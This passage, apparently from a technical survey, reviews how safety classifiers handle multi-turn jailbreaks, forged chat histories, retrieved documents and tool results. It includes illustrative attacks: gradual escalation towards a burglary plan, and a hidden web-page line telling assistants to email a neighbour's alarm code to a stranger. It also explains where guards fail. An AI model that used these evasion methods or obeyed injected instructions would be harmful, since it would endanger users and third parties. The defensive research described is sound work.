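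They then took five Crescendo conversations that had worked on both models. For each one, they kept the final harmful reply fixed and changed how much of the conversation came before it. With p for a user message, r for a reply and n for the number of turns, the model reads the last k turns:

input(k) = p_{n−k+1}, r_{n−k+1}, …, p_n, r_n

harmful share(k) = tokens of r_n that the probe marks as harmful / all tokens of r_n

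At k = 1 the input is only the last request and reply, and at k = n it is the full conversation. The final reply is identical in both, so any change in the harmful share must come from the added turns.

The share tended to fall as k rose, in both models. It usually dropped sharply once the researchers added one earlier turn. The exception was a conversation about firearms, which may have been unlike the probes' training examples. With the full conversation included, the harmful reply's activations were closer to those for harmless text than to those for harmful text. Bullwinkel and colleagues plot the shares for each conversation but do not list the numbers.

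They also changed what came before the final reply in three other ways.

| What the model reads before the final reply | Share of the reply marked as harmful |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | Low |
| The same conversation as a single user message, without the markers for assistant turns | Almost the same |
| The full conversation, with the earlier assistant replies masked | Higher in some conversations, little changed in others |
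| A direct statement of the harmful aim, with no conversation | Much higher |

Masking stops the model from using the earlier replies when it processes the final one. In some conversations, then, the assistant's earlier words had helped make the final reply look harmless. In the others, the researchers suspect that the main reason was the user's mild wording. The masking test can't show how much each side contributes, because the user's later messages may still have contained information from the replies they referred to.

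Five conversations are a very small sample, and all of them used one attack on two versions of one model. The researchers also didn't add earlier turns to harmless replies or unrelated turns to harmful ones. A probe trained only on single exchanges might mark fewer tokens as harmful after any long history. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness. The safest conclusion is that high accuracy on single exchanges does not carry over to the end of a long conversation, and that developers have to test accuracy there separately.

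### Using history without being misled by it

A guard needs the assistant's earlier answers to tell what "the second" or "those" refers to, but the same answers make the plan for the neighbour's house look like the natural next step in a calm discussion of home security. Each answer goes only slightly further than the one before, so a guard that judges what is normal by the conversation so far may never find a turn that stands out.

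One possible solution is to use the history only to work out what the user is asking for. The guard would first rewrite the last message as a complete request, such as "Make a plan for a particular house, based on the weaknesses of this kind of alarm", and then judge the reply as an answer to that request. The last row of the table above gives some reason to think this could work, because the same reply looked much more harmful after a plain statement of the aim. But Bullwinkel and colleagues supplied the true aim themselves, whereas a guard would have to infer it and could mistake an alarm installer's question for a burglar's.

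### Three ways to judge a long conversation

Existing guards differ in what they judge and in whether they wait for the latest reply.

| Design | What the guard reads | In the alarm conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each exchange separately | The latest request and reply | It can catch an explicit break-in plan, but only once the plan exists. It may miss a reply that depends on earlier answers. |
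| Judge the latest reply with the full history | Everything up to and including the reply | It can resolve the references, but the calm history may make the plan look ordinary. |
| Judge the history before the latest reply | Everything up to the user's latest message | It can act before the assistant writes the plan, but has to predict what the plan will contain. |

Guards that judge each turn separately tend to react late. *SafeDream* (2026) tested several of them on multi-turn attacks and notes that they can detect an attack only after harmful content has appeared. Detection at that point may be soon enough if the system withholds the reply, but the assistant may already have given away useful parts of the answer in earlier turns.

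The second design can use an existing model. *TRACE* adapted Llama Guard 3 by giving it the full conversation and asking whether the last message was safe. Under the new instructions, the guard had to consider where the conversation was heading and mark even a harmless-looking message as unsafe if the conversation was steering towards harm. The guard ran after every reply, and the system replaced flagged replies with refusals.

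The researchers tested it on 120 harmful goals with seven kinds of multi-turn attack, most of which made several attempts at each goal. They compared it with an unprotected Llama 3.1 8B and with their own system, also called TRACE, which is the same model trained to assess the conversation before it answers. The table gives the share of goals that the attacks achieved.

| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 with full history | TRACE |
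|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 49.1% | 14.2% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8% | 25.8% | 20.0% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 89.2% | 20.8% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 94.2% | 21.7% |
| Average of all seven | 74.9% | 55.1% | 14.5% |

With the full history, Llama Guard 3 stopped about a third of the Crescendo attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and hardly any of the X-Teaming ones, so access to the history was not enough for this guard. The experiment doesn't show whether the history helped at all, because the researchers didn't run Llama Guard 3 without it. TRACE's advantage may come mostly from its training, which covered conversations from five of the seven attack methods, including Crescendo. But it did almost as well on the other two, with attack success rates of about 20%.

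TRACE also records signs of manipulation, such as a gradual narrowing towards a harmful topic. It found at least one sign in 4% of first turns in the attacks and in 85% of seventh turns, while the rate in harmless conversations stayed near zero. This suggests that evidence builds up over a conversation for a model trained to look for it. TRACE and the adapted guard both allowed more than 90% of harmless but sensitive requests. These were single requests, so the results don't show how often either would interrupt a long, harmless conversation.

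Guo and colleagues compared the second and third designs more directly. They gave three guards the full history up to the user's latest message, either with or without the assistant's reply to it. When a guard flagged something, the system added a warning to the assistant's prompt. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. Without a guard, it produced harmful content in 86.4% of harmful conversations and wrongly refused in 8.9% of harmless ones.

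| Guard | Harmful conversations that produced harm, without the latest reply | The same, with the reply | Harmless conversations with a refusal, without the latest reply | The same, with the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 61.4% | 53.0% | 21.9% | 23.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.3% | 51.5% | 33.6% | 31.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 29.5% | 37.1% | 55.5% | 32.2% |

Reading the latest reply helped Llama Guard 3, made almost no difference to Llama Guard 4 and appeared to hurt gpt-oss-safeguard, partly because it made that guard less strict. Without the reply, gpt-oss-safeguard intervened on 76% of turns in harmful conversations and 23% of turns in harmless ones. With the reply, those rates fell to 54% and 13%, so it let more harm through but also caused fewer needless refusals. For a fair comparison, Guo and colleagues would have had to set each guard to the same false positive rate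 with and without the reply.

Guo and colleagues' own monitor, TrajSafe, did much better than any of these guards without reading the latest reply. It reads the history and the user's new message, then either does nothing or advises the assistant, for example to ask what the user wants the answer for. With TrajSafe, the rate of harm fell to 9.8% in harmful conversations, and the assistant needlessly refused in 11.6% of harmless ones. On tasks from a separate benchmark, TrajSafe reduced harm from 73.1% to 15.4%, compared with 32.7% when gpt-oss-safeguard was used without the reply. TrajSafe has only 3 billion parameters, so its training on whole conversations probably matters more than its size. Its wider choice of responses may also help.

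### A detector that leaves out the final reply

The security company Zscaler has tested a detector of the third kind on a larger scale. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, describe a model that works in two stages:

1. An encoder reads each user or assistant message separately, with a marker for its role, and produces a summary vector.
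2. A second, smaller model reads the sequence of summaries, looks back at individual words where necessary, and gives the conversation one score.

In use, the detector drops the final assistant message and classifies the conversation based on everything through the user's last message. The test set contained 14,038 conversations, 42% of which were attacks.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
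|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading only the last four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Zscaler detector with a simple average of the message summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Full Zscaler detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that much of the evidence is in the order of messages and the links between them. Averaging also dilutes the few messages that matter most, as it did with probes on long prompts.

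These results probably overstate how well the detector would do elsewhere. Its harmless training and test conversations came largely from the same collections, although the researchers removed duplicates. Claude Opus 4.7 did not have this advantage. If only 1 in 1,000 conversations were an attack, about 3% of the detector's flags would be correct.

The detector may also fail to follow some references because it reads at most 256 tokens of each message and only the latest 24 messages. If the assistant's list of alarms ran to 400 tokens, the third alarm might be cut off. The detector would then lack the text that a later question about "the third" refers to.

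Hu and colleagues at Zscaler also examined how much weight the detector gave to the words in each message. Later user messages received a much larger share of the weight in attacks than in harmless conversations, where the largest share went to the fourth message, normally the assistant's second reply. The researchers suggest that the detector uses early replies to confirm that a conversation is innocent. If so, an attacker could exploit this by starting with a few harmless questions. But these weights are only a rough guide to what determines a verdict, and the researchers did not test the detector without the assistant's messages.

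### The comparison nobody seems to have made

Removing the assistant's earlier answers and changing nothing else would show what they contribute. No published study appears to have done this for a safety classifier on both harmful and harmless conversations. Qiu and Li varied how much user history their detector read, as did Sheta and colleagues, but neither study gave a detector the assistant's replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues' masking test comes closest, but it covers five harmful conversations and no harmless ones.

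Other kinds of models have faced similar tests, with mixed results:

- *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested models that look for contradictions between a user's requirements. They did best with only the beginning and end of each assistant reply, and the full replies gave no further benefit.
- *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) removed the assistant's content from fixed conversations and left the user's messages unchanged. In one type of task, models then often overlooked a constraint that the user had mentioned in passing and the assistant had restated. In another type, the removal made hardly any difference.
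- Huang and colleagues found that removing the assistant's earlier replies partly restored accuracy on maths problems spread over several turns, probably because premature answers had got in the way.

The *Hy-MultiTurn* result is the most relevant to gradual escalation. When an assistant restates what the user wants, for example by saying "So you need this to work while your neighbour is away", a scattered aim becomes easier to recognise. Reading that sentence might help a guard recognise the aim too. The other two results suggest that the guard may not need the full text of every answer.

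A proper test would use the same conversations with and without the assistant's messages, replacing each removed message with a placeholder so that the number of turns stayed the same. The harmless conversations would need to be as long as the escalating ones and refer back to earlier answers as often. Researchers would also have to train a separate version of the classifier for each condition, because a version trained on only one would be at a disadvantage on the other. They could then compare recall at the same false positive rate.

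### Who wrote the assistant's messages

A guard that relies on the assistant's earlier answers also needs a way to verify that the assistant wrote them. Many applications send the full conversation to the model with every new message, and the sender can alter earlier messages. In the alarm conversation, a user could insert a false assistant message such as "I have checked your installer licence." The guard might then treat the request for a plan as legitimate, even though nobody had checked the licence.

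*When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined plugins that add chatbots to websites. In eight of them, used on 8,000 websites, the visitor's browser sends the full message history, and the plugin does not check that it is genuine. An attacker can therefore rewrite the assistant's earlier messages or add new ones, and seven of the eight plugins also accept forged system messages. At least some logs keep the assistant's original opening message even when the attacker has replaced it, so someone reviewing them later would read a different conversation from the one the model received.

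Forged messages can also put the blame on the wrong person or system. If the caller inserts a harmful answer, a guard that labels the full conversation may record a failure by an assistant that actually refused.

A model's activations don't reliably show whether the assistant's earlier answers are real or forged. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' test, removing the markers for assistant turns barely changed the activations, and four of the five attacks still worked as a single user message. They don't consider this a practical attack because the attacker has to supply the assistant's answers, but anyone who forges a history already does that. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports a similar result from a test that put an entire conversation inside user tags. Probes that measure which role a model assigns to text rated the assistant's passages 92% "assistant" and 1% "user". The model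 apparently assigned roles by the style of the text rather than by the tags.

Role markers could in principle prevent this, because chat systems reserve special tokens for them that ordinary text cannot contain. But *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested were highly susceptible to text that imitates another role. According to the paper, models learn cues other than the markers, and these work well on training data but fail when someone tries to deceive the model. A guard built on a language model may have learned the same cues. Even correct markers would not help against a caller who is allowed to send messages in the assistant's role.

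The application therefore has to supply this information. It can store the conversation on the server and ignore any history the browser sends. If callers need to send their own history, the application can compare it with the stored copy and label each assistant message for the guard as generated by the model or supplied by the caller. Developers can have good reasons to supply assistant messages, such as giving the assistant an example of a good answer, so a mismatch alone does not indicate an attack.

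The guard can still use an assistant message supplied by the caller to work out what "the second" refers to. But it should trust that message no more than the caller's other text, and treat any claim in it about the user's licence as the caller's claim. Even a genuine assistant message doesn't prove that what it says is true. The assistant may have accepted a false statement from the user, and an agent's explanations can persuade the model that reviews its actions.

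## Adding retrieved documents to the classifier's input

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question. It then adds the best matches to the assistant's prompt so the assistant can use them in its answer.

A developer who adds a guard to such a system has to decide what to do with these passages.

| What the developer does | Advantage | Risk |
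|---|---|---|
| Merges the passages into the user's message | The guard can read the same prompt as the assistant, so this takes no extra work | The guard may overlook the request among the passages, or judge the passages as if the user had written them |
| Passes them in a separate, labelled field | The guard can use them to interpret the request and the reply | The guard has to have learned what the label means |
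| Has a guard judge each passage alone, before the assistant reads it | The application can remove a harmful passage early | A passage may be harmful only in combination with the question |
| Leaves them out | They can't affect the verdict | The guard may not understand a reply that refers to them |

Companies use different methods. AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data* warns that guardrails on Amazon Bedrock, its platform for AI applications, check the user's input and the reply but not the retrieved references. *NeMo Guardrails* offers "retrieval rails", which can reject a passage or alter it, for example by masking sensitive data, before it reaches the assistant. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a service that lets developers check retrieved text without generating a reply. Microsoft checks a document separately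 if the developer has tagged it.

### The same requests with and without documents

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, first posted in October 2025, tests how classifiers behave when the user's message includes retrieved passages. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven benchmarks. For each request, they searched English Wikipedia and put the request and the five most relevant passages into one message. Eight language models produced 54,179 replies to these messages.

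Five guards judged each request with and without the passages. They also judged each reply twice, once after the request alone and once after the request with its passages. The guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general-purpose OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, prompted with Llama Guard's instructions.

The main measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = cases in which the verdict changes / all cases

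A flip can be positive, correcting a wrong verdict, or negative, replacing a right verdict with a wrong one.

| | Requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Average share of flips that were negative | 72% | 64% (hand-labelled sample) |

Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on requests, at 24%, and about 90% of its flips were negative. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, its verdict would change on 240. It would miss about 216 that it had caught without the passages and catch about 24 that it had missed, for a net increase of about 192 misses.

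The evidence on replies is weaker because the replies had no labels, so the researchers checked 150 flipped verdicts by hand, 30 for each guard. The share of flips that made a correct verdict wrong ranged from 80% for Llama Guard 4 to 33% for Llama Guard 3. In Llama Guard 3's sample, the passages corrected more verdicts than they spoiled.

The researchers conclude that the passages often make guards miss harmful replies they had previously flagged, but the passages also caused new false alarms. The researchers labelled 200 flips in the guards' verdicts, including 50 on replies to harmless requests. Of the 200, 107 went from "unsafe" to "safe" and 93 went the other way. 127 flips were negative, meaning that a correct verdict became wrong. At most 107 of these could be missed harmful replies, so at least 20 were new false alarms.

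A guard's stability on requests was a poor guide to its stability on replies. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the five guards on requests but the most stable Llama Guard on replies, while gpt-oss-20b went from second most stable on requests to least stable on replies. Stability on replies also depended on which model wrote them. Llama Guard 2 and 4 had their lowest flip rates on replies from Gemma 7B, while gpt-oss-20b had its highest. Developers therefore need to test a guard with the assistant it will monitor.

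### Number, relevance and choice of documents

One passage was enough to cause most of the flips. On replies, gpt-oss-20b's flip rate rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight, while the other guards' rates rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. On requests, the number of passages affected Llama Guard 4 the most and had little effect on three of the five guards.

The number of missed requests can grow even when the flip rate stays steady. When the number of retrieved passages increased from one to ten, the share of flips on requests that were negative rose from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3 and from 55% to 95% for Llama Guard 4. If Llama Guard 4's flip rate had stayed at 20%, the net increase in missed requests would have gone from about 20 per 1,000 to about 179.

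The researchers also replaced the relevant passages with random ones from Wikipedia. On replies, this lowered the flip rate by 1.4 to 2.6 points for every guard except gpt-oss-120b. On requests, it lowered the rate for three guards but raised it for Llama Guard 4 and, slightly, for Llama Guard 2. Random passages therefore also change verdicts, though usually slightly fewer than relevant ones do.

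The search method made a modest difference. The main tests used BM25, which finds passages that share words with the request. Switching to Contriever, which compares meanings, lowered the flip rate for all five guards on requests and for four on replies, but many flips remained.

Some of the flips that appear with the first passage could come from the wording of the merged message rather than from the passage itself. The merged message adds the instruction "answer the following question" and the headings "Documents" and "Question", none of which appears in the bare request. To check this, the researchers would have had to test the same wording with no passages.

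### A shift towards "safe"

On harmless requests, by contrast, the passages reduced false positives overall. The researchers tested the guards on 1,569 requests from two benchmarks that measure how often models refuse innocent questions. With five passages, the guards changed their verdicts on about 14% of the requests, and only 33% of those changes were from correct to incorrect.

On average, 72% of flips on harmful requests and 67% of flips on harmless ones were towards "safe". These similar rates suggest that the passages made the guards more lenient without helping them tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers propose that guards may associate informational text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when a longer input lowers their confidence.

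Lowering the guard's threshold might correct its leniency, but it wouldn't correct all the flips. A lower threshold only moves verdicts towards "unsafe", and roughly 30% of the flips in both tests already went in that direction. The study doesn't compare the guards at a fixed false positive rate, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they would lose after such an adjustment.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they had the gpt-oss models reason for longer. This lowered gpt-oss-120b's flip rate by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on replies, but gpt-oss-20b ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Second, they warned the guards that the user's message might contain retrieved documents and told them to ignore those documents. Flip rates fell for three of the five guards on requests and for all five on replies. But on requests, negative flips became a larger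 share of all flips for four of the five guards.

Both remedies left the documents and the request in one message, so the guard had to infer where the documents ended. The results therefore don't show whether a labelled field for the documents would work better.

### How long documents hide a request

Some applications retrieve much more text than ten Wikipedia passages. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful and harmless samples in harmless Wikipedia text, producing inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 15 guards, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. On average, recall fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs, while the share of harmless samples judged correctly fell by 1.3 points.

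| Guard | Recall at 256 words | At 1,024 words | At 4,096 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

Some of WildGuard's decline comes from outputs that contained no readable verdict, which the researchers counted as errors.

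Length alone explains only a minority of the loss. In a second test, Chen and colleagues filled the input with copies of the harmful sample instead of Wikipedia text. Average recall then fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with a fall from 76.0% to 25.1% with the Wikipedia filler. The main cause is dilution, which they measure by the harmful sample's share of the input:

s = words in the sample / words in the full input

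Recall on harmful requests was 73.7% when the request made up at least half of the input and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. A 15-word question merged with five Wikipedia passages of 1,000 characters each (roughly 800 words in total) makes up less than 2% of the classifier's input.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that extra passages cause few extra flips, partly because the flip rate doesn't distinguish new misses from new catches. The layouts also differed. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* always put the request last, under its own heading, while Chen and colleagues placed the sample at various points in the text. The two studies do agree about some models. The gpt-oss guards lost little recall at 1,000 words, and Llama Guard 4 lost a lot.

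The most direct remedy is to remove the filler. When Chen and colleagues gave six guards only the harmful sample, average recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they kept an equal amount of filler instead, recall fell to 24.0%.

In practice, the harmful words aren't known in advance, so Chen and colleagues also split the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole input if the guard flagged any piece. With the piece size adjusted to the length and type of input, the average F1 score rose from 64.9 to 82.0. However, more pieces mean more chances for a false alarm, as with repeated checks on an unfinished reply.

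Cutting a text at arbitrary points can also separate a question from the passage that explains it. A RAG application doesn't need such cuts to find the user's request, because it adds the passages itself and can identify where the user's words begin and end.

### When a document should change the verdict

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* assumes that a guard should give the same verdict with or without the retrieved documents. This is right when the documents are harmless and irrelevant to the request. For example, a request for help with a burglary is just as harmful when it comes with five gardening articles.

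The premise fails when the meaning of the request or the reply depends on a document. Suppose the user in the alarm conversation writes, "Do what this page describes at my neighbour's house." The page could explain how to fit a sensor or how to disable one, and a guard that doesn't read it must give the same verdict in both cases. The same applies to a reply such as "Follow steps 3 to 7 on the page."

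It also fails when the document is harmful, because the assistant can pass on information that it wouldn't have provided from memory. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested this with 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles answer. Five open models received each question with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. The table shows the share of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

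| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The models gave the fewest correct answers when given random documents, partly because they often replied that the documents didn't contain the information. That kind of refusal offers no protection once the search finds a document that contains it.

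The questions were identical in every column, so a guard that reads only the question couldn't detect when a dangerous answer was likely. If the guard also read the documents, it could find the dangerous answer there before the assistant repeated it.

Checking the reply afterwards is not always reliable. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard to classify the replies, and counted a reply as harmful if at least two flagged it. By this measure, too, all five models did worst with documents that contained the answer. But the guards flagged fewer replies than were accurate, and they probably should have flagged some of those they let through, typically descriptions of historical events and nonviolent crimes. The guards' results also differed: ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of replies about fraud, while the other two flagged about 15% and 16%.

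### Why a document can't always be judged alone

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that most unsafe replies don't come from unsafe documents. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe replies 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% of the time with safe documents. Of its unsafe replies in the retrieval setting, 81.8% came from safe documents, so screening out every unsafe document before the model read it would probably not have prevented most of them.

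Indira Saravanan and Fraser's results only partly agree. When the documents covered the topic but lacked the answer, three of their five models were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi-4's rate of harmful replies rose slightly, and Qwen 2.5's rose clearly. Qwen refused one question when it had no documents, but when given documents, it wrote that they lacked the information and then supplied it from memory.

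The two findings may fit together because a document can be safe in itself and still answer a harmful question. An encyclopaedia article about explosives is safe for most readers, but it may contain what someone planning an attack needs. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* sorted documents by whether they were safe, not by whether they answered the question. A guard that screens documents should therefore classify each document with the user's question as context.

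### What existing document checks measure

Most of the document checks that companies describe don't look for this kind of harm. Microsoft's documentation for the older Foundry portal lists two checks for tagged documents. The first looks for hidden instructions and returns two true-or-false values, one for whether it detected an attack and one for whether it filtered the content. The second measures groundedness, meaning whether the documents support the reply.

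Microsoft's newer system can check what an agent's tools return for hate, violence and other harms, but only if the developer turns this on. In Microsoft's example, an agent checks the user's input and the final answer for violence but not tool responses, so violent text in a page the agent retrieves would reach it unchecked.

AWS and IBM also use the documents mainly to judge the quality of the answer. AWS's contextual grounding check filters replies that a company's data doesn't support or that don't address the user's question. IBM's guard, described in *Granite Guardian* (2024), checks whether the documents are relevant to the question, whether the reply is grounded in them and whether it answers the question. Its checks for harm in prompts and replies are separate from these.

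A grounded reply can still be dangerous. If the web page in the alarm conversation explains how to defeat the alarm and the assistant repeats the method accurately, the reply would pass both the groundedness and relevance tests. A groundedness check is therefore the wrong way to keep harmful content in documents out of replies.

ServiceNow's guard, described in *AprielGuard* (2025), is closer to what such a system needs. Its developers trained it on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and gave it a separate field for the text it judges, which can be a conversation or a single document. It checks the whole of a document for both harmful content and attacks, while in a conversation it checks the assistant's reply for harm and the user's message for attacks. The developers also tested it on long inputs, including retrieval cases, with small amounts of malicious text hidden in harmless material.

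That test measures whether a guard can find harm in a long document, but a guard for a RAG system also has to keep its verdict on a request steady when the documents are harmless. None of these studies compares the four ways of handling documents on the same conversations. Developers can start by measuring the flip rate on their own traffic, which requires a second run of the guard but no labels. Reviewers then have to read only the cases in which the verdict changed and decide whether the documents justified the change.

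## Checking tool results and the actions that follow them

An agent reads new text as it works, and it can act on that text by sending an email or changing a file. A bad tool result can therefore do damage even when the agent's final message to the user looks harmless.

The main danger is prompt injection. *AgentDoG* (2026), which describes a guard for agents, distinguishes direct injection, where malicious instructions sit inside an otherwise ordinary user prompt, from indirect injection, where they sit in outside content such as a web page, a document or a screenshot. Tool results that contain no instructions can still mislead an agent if they are false.

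### Three questions about a tool result

A guard can check whether a tool result contains harmful material, whether it contains instructions aimed at the assistant, and whether it caused the assistant's next action. These checks can give different answers, for example when the user asks the assistant to read a web page about an alarm and email the neighbour a plan for fitting it.

| What the page contains | Harmful material? | Instructions to the assistant? | What the assistant does next | Did that text cause the action? |
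|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method for disabling the alarm | Yes | No | Emails a fitting plan that leaves the method out | No |
| A hidden line telling assistants to send the neighbour's alarm code to a stranger | No | Yes | Emails only the plan | No |
| The same hidden line | No | Yes | Emails the code to the stranger | Yes |
| A false claim that the sensor needs no battery | No, but it is wrong | No | Emails a plan without the battery | Yes |

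A filter for violent or criminal content would probably let the hidden line through because it contains nothing dangerous to read, and a scanner for instructions would let through the false claim about the battery.

The question about cause is the hardest because answering it requires knowing what the agent would have done without the text. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* treats this as a causal inference problem. Its detector builds a graph of how data and trust pass from one step to the next, then uses the graph to infer what would have happened without the text. Most guards only look for actions that don't fit the user's request. Such a mismatch doesn't prove that an injection was responsible, since the agent may have made its own mistake, but it may still be reason enough to block the action.

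### Before the assistant reads, or before it acts

A system can scan each tool result before the assistant reads it, or judge each proposed action before the tool runs.

A scanner can remove hidden instructions before the assistant sees them. But its verdict can't depend on the assistant's response, so it must be the same in the second and third rows of the table. The scanner may also block a useful article on computer security that quotes an injection as an example.

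An action check has better evidence than a check on the tool result, because the agent has already proposed an action. It can let the agent keep working with a suspicious page as long as the agent's actions serve the user. But it has to run before every tool call, and it doesn't catch false information that the assistant repeats in its answer.

The action check also needs the record of earlier steps, since attackers can split a harmful task into steps that each look ordinary. *SciTrace* (2026), a safety system for scientific agents, checks the whole chain of tool calls. It detected 78.8% of the harmful combinations that single-step monitors missed.

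Some systems use both checks. LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail system, combines a scanner for injections and jailbreaks with a check on whether the agent's reasoning still matches the user's request. Claude Code also has an injection scanner and a classifier that approves actions.

### TS-Guard: judging one proposed action

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, present a guard that runs before each tool call. TS-Guard makes three predictions:

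(h_t, v_t, y_t) = TS-Guard(u, H_t, a_t)

H_t = (a_0, o_0), (a_1, o_1), …, (a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

Here u is the user's request, a_t is the action the agent proposes at step t, and H_t is the history of earlier actions a and the tool results o they returned. The target is a_t, and the rest is context. TS-Guard writes a short analysis and then predicts whether the request is harmful (h_t), whether the action is linked to an outside attack (v_t), and how unsafe the action is (y_t). The rating y_t is 0 for safe, 0.5 for doubtful or 1 for clearly unsafe. In the tests, the guard also received descriptions of the available tools.

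The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose open model, and trained it on about 2,200 labelled steps by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same input, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The score is

reward = 1 − (number of wrong predictions) / 3

An answer that judges the request and the attack correctly but the action incorrectly still gets two-thirds of the full score. Rewarding all three predictions led to higher F1 scores and fewer false positives than rewarding only the safety rating.

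Mou and colleagues tested the guard on steps from AgentHarm, where users make harmful requests, and from AgentDojo, where attackers plant tasks in the data an agent reads. The false positive rates in this table follow from the accuracy, recall and numbers of safe and unsafe steps they report.

| Guard | AgentHarm recall | AgentHarm false positive rate | AgentDojo recall | AgentDojo false positive rate |
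|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81.3% | 18.0% | 21.9% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.0% | 30.6% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.2% | 78.2% | 100% | 62.2% |
| ShieldAgent | 95.6% | 91.3% | 97.2% | 53.8% |
| TS-Guard | 97.0% | 46.1% | 89.5% | 7.4% |

The two content guards caught most of the harmful requests but missed most of the injected actions, which tend to be ordinary things like sending an email. GPT-4o and ShieldAgent, a guard for agents, caught nearly all of the injected actions but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. According to the researchers, this is because many guards tend to flag whatever the agent does next if there is an injection anywhere in the history.

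TS-Guard did far better on AgentDojo, but on AgentHarm it flagged nearly half of the harmless steps. Its performance also depends on what the system does with doubtful actions (those rated 0.5), which the table counts as flagged. If the system blocked only actions rated 1, TS-Guard would catch 52.8% of the injected actions on AgentDojo and flag 0.8% of the harmless ones.

The AgentDojo test leaves out some difficult cases, because it excludes steps that served the attacker's task without changing anything and so had ambiguous effects. If the agent looked up the neighbour's alarm code because the hidden line told it to, but hadn't yet sent it, the test would skip that step, even though it would be a good moment to intervene in practice.

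### Stopping the agent or telling it what is wrong

Ending the task at the first alarm also loses the user's legitimate work. Mou and colleagues compared this approach with TS-Flow, which passes TS-Guard's analysis to the agent and lets it choose another action. The results below are for GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
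| LlamaFirewall using TS-Guard, which stops the agent | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| TS-Flow using TS-Guard, which gives feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Giving the agent feedback protected it about as well as stopping it, and the agent completed twice as many tasks. But the improvement over having no guard depended on the agent. Qwen2.5-14B completed about 43% of its tasks with or without TS-Flow.

The guard's explanation seems to matter as much as its safety rating. In another test of the Qwen agent, 86.5% of attacks hidden in tool results succeeded without a guard. The success rate fell to 26.0% when the agent received only the safety rating, and to 7.0% when it received the full analysis.

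### StepGuard: a risk source is not an unsafe action

An agent that reads a poisoned page and ignores the hidden line has done nothing wrong. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, build their guard around this distinction. Its output has four parts:

(Y, B, R, S) = StepGuard(X)

The input X is either a finished record or a proposed action preceded by the request, tool descriptions and history. Y is the verdict, safe or unsafe. B is whether a risk source is present, R is its type, and S can identify the unsafe step. B is positive whenever the record contains an injection, whereas TS-Guard's second prediction, v_t, concerns whether the injection caused the current action.

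The page with the hidden line shows how the labels work.

| What the agent does | Risk source | Verdict | Unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the page, then emails the alarm code to the stranger | Indirect injection | Unsafe | The email |
| Reads the page, refuses to send the code and stops | Indirect injection | Safe | None |
| Reads the page, warns the user about the hidden line and emails only the plan | Indirect injection | Safe | None |
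| Reads a clean page and emails the plan | None | Safe | None |

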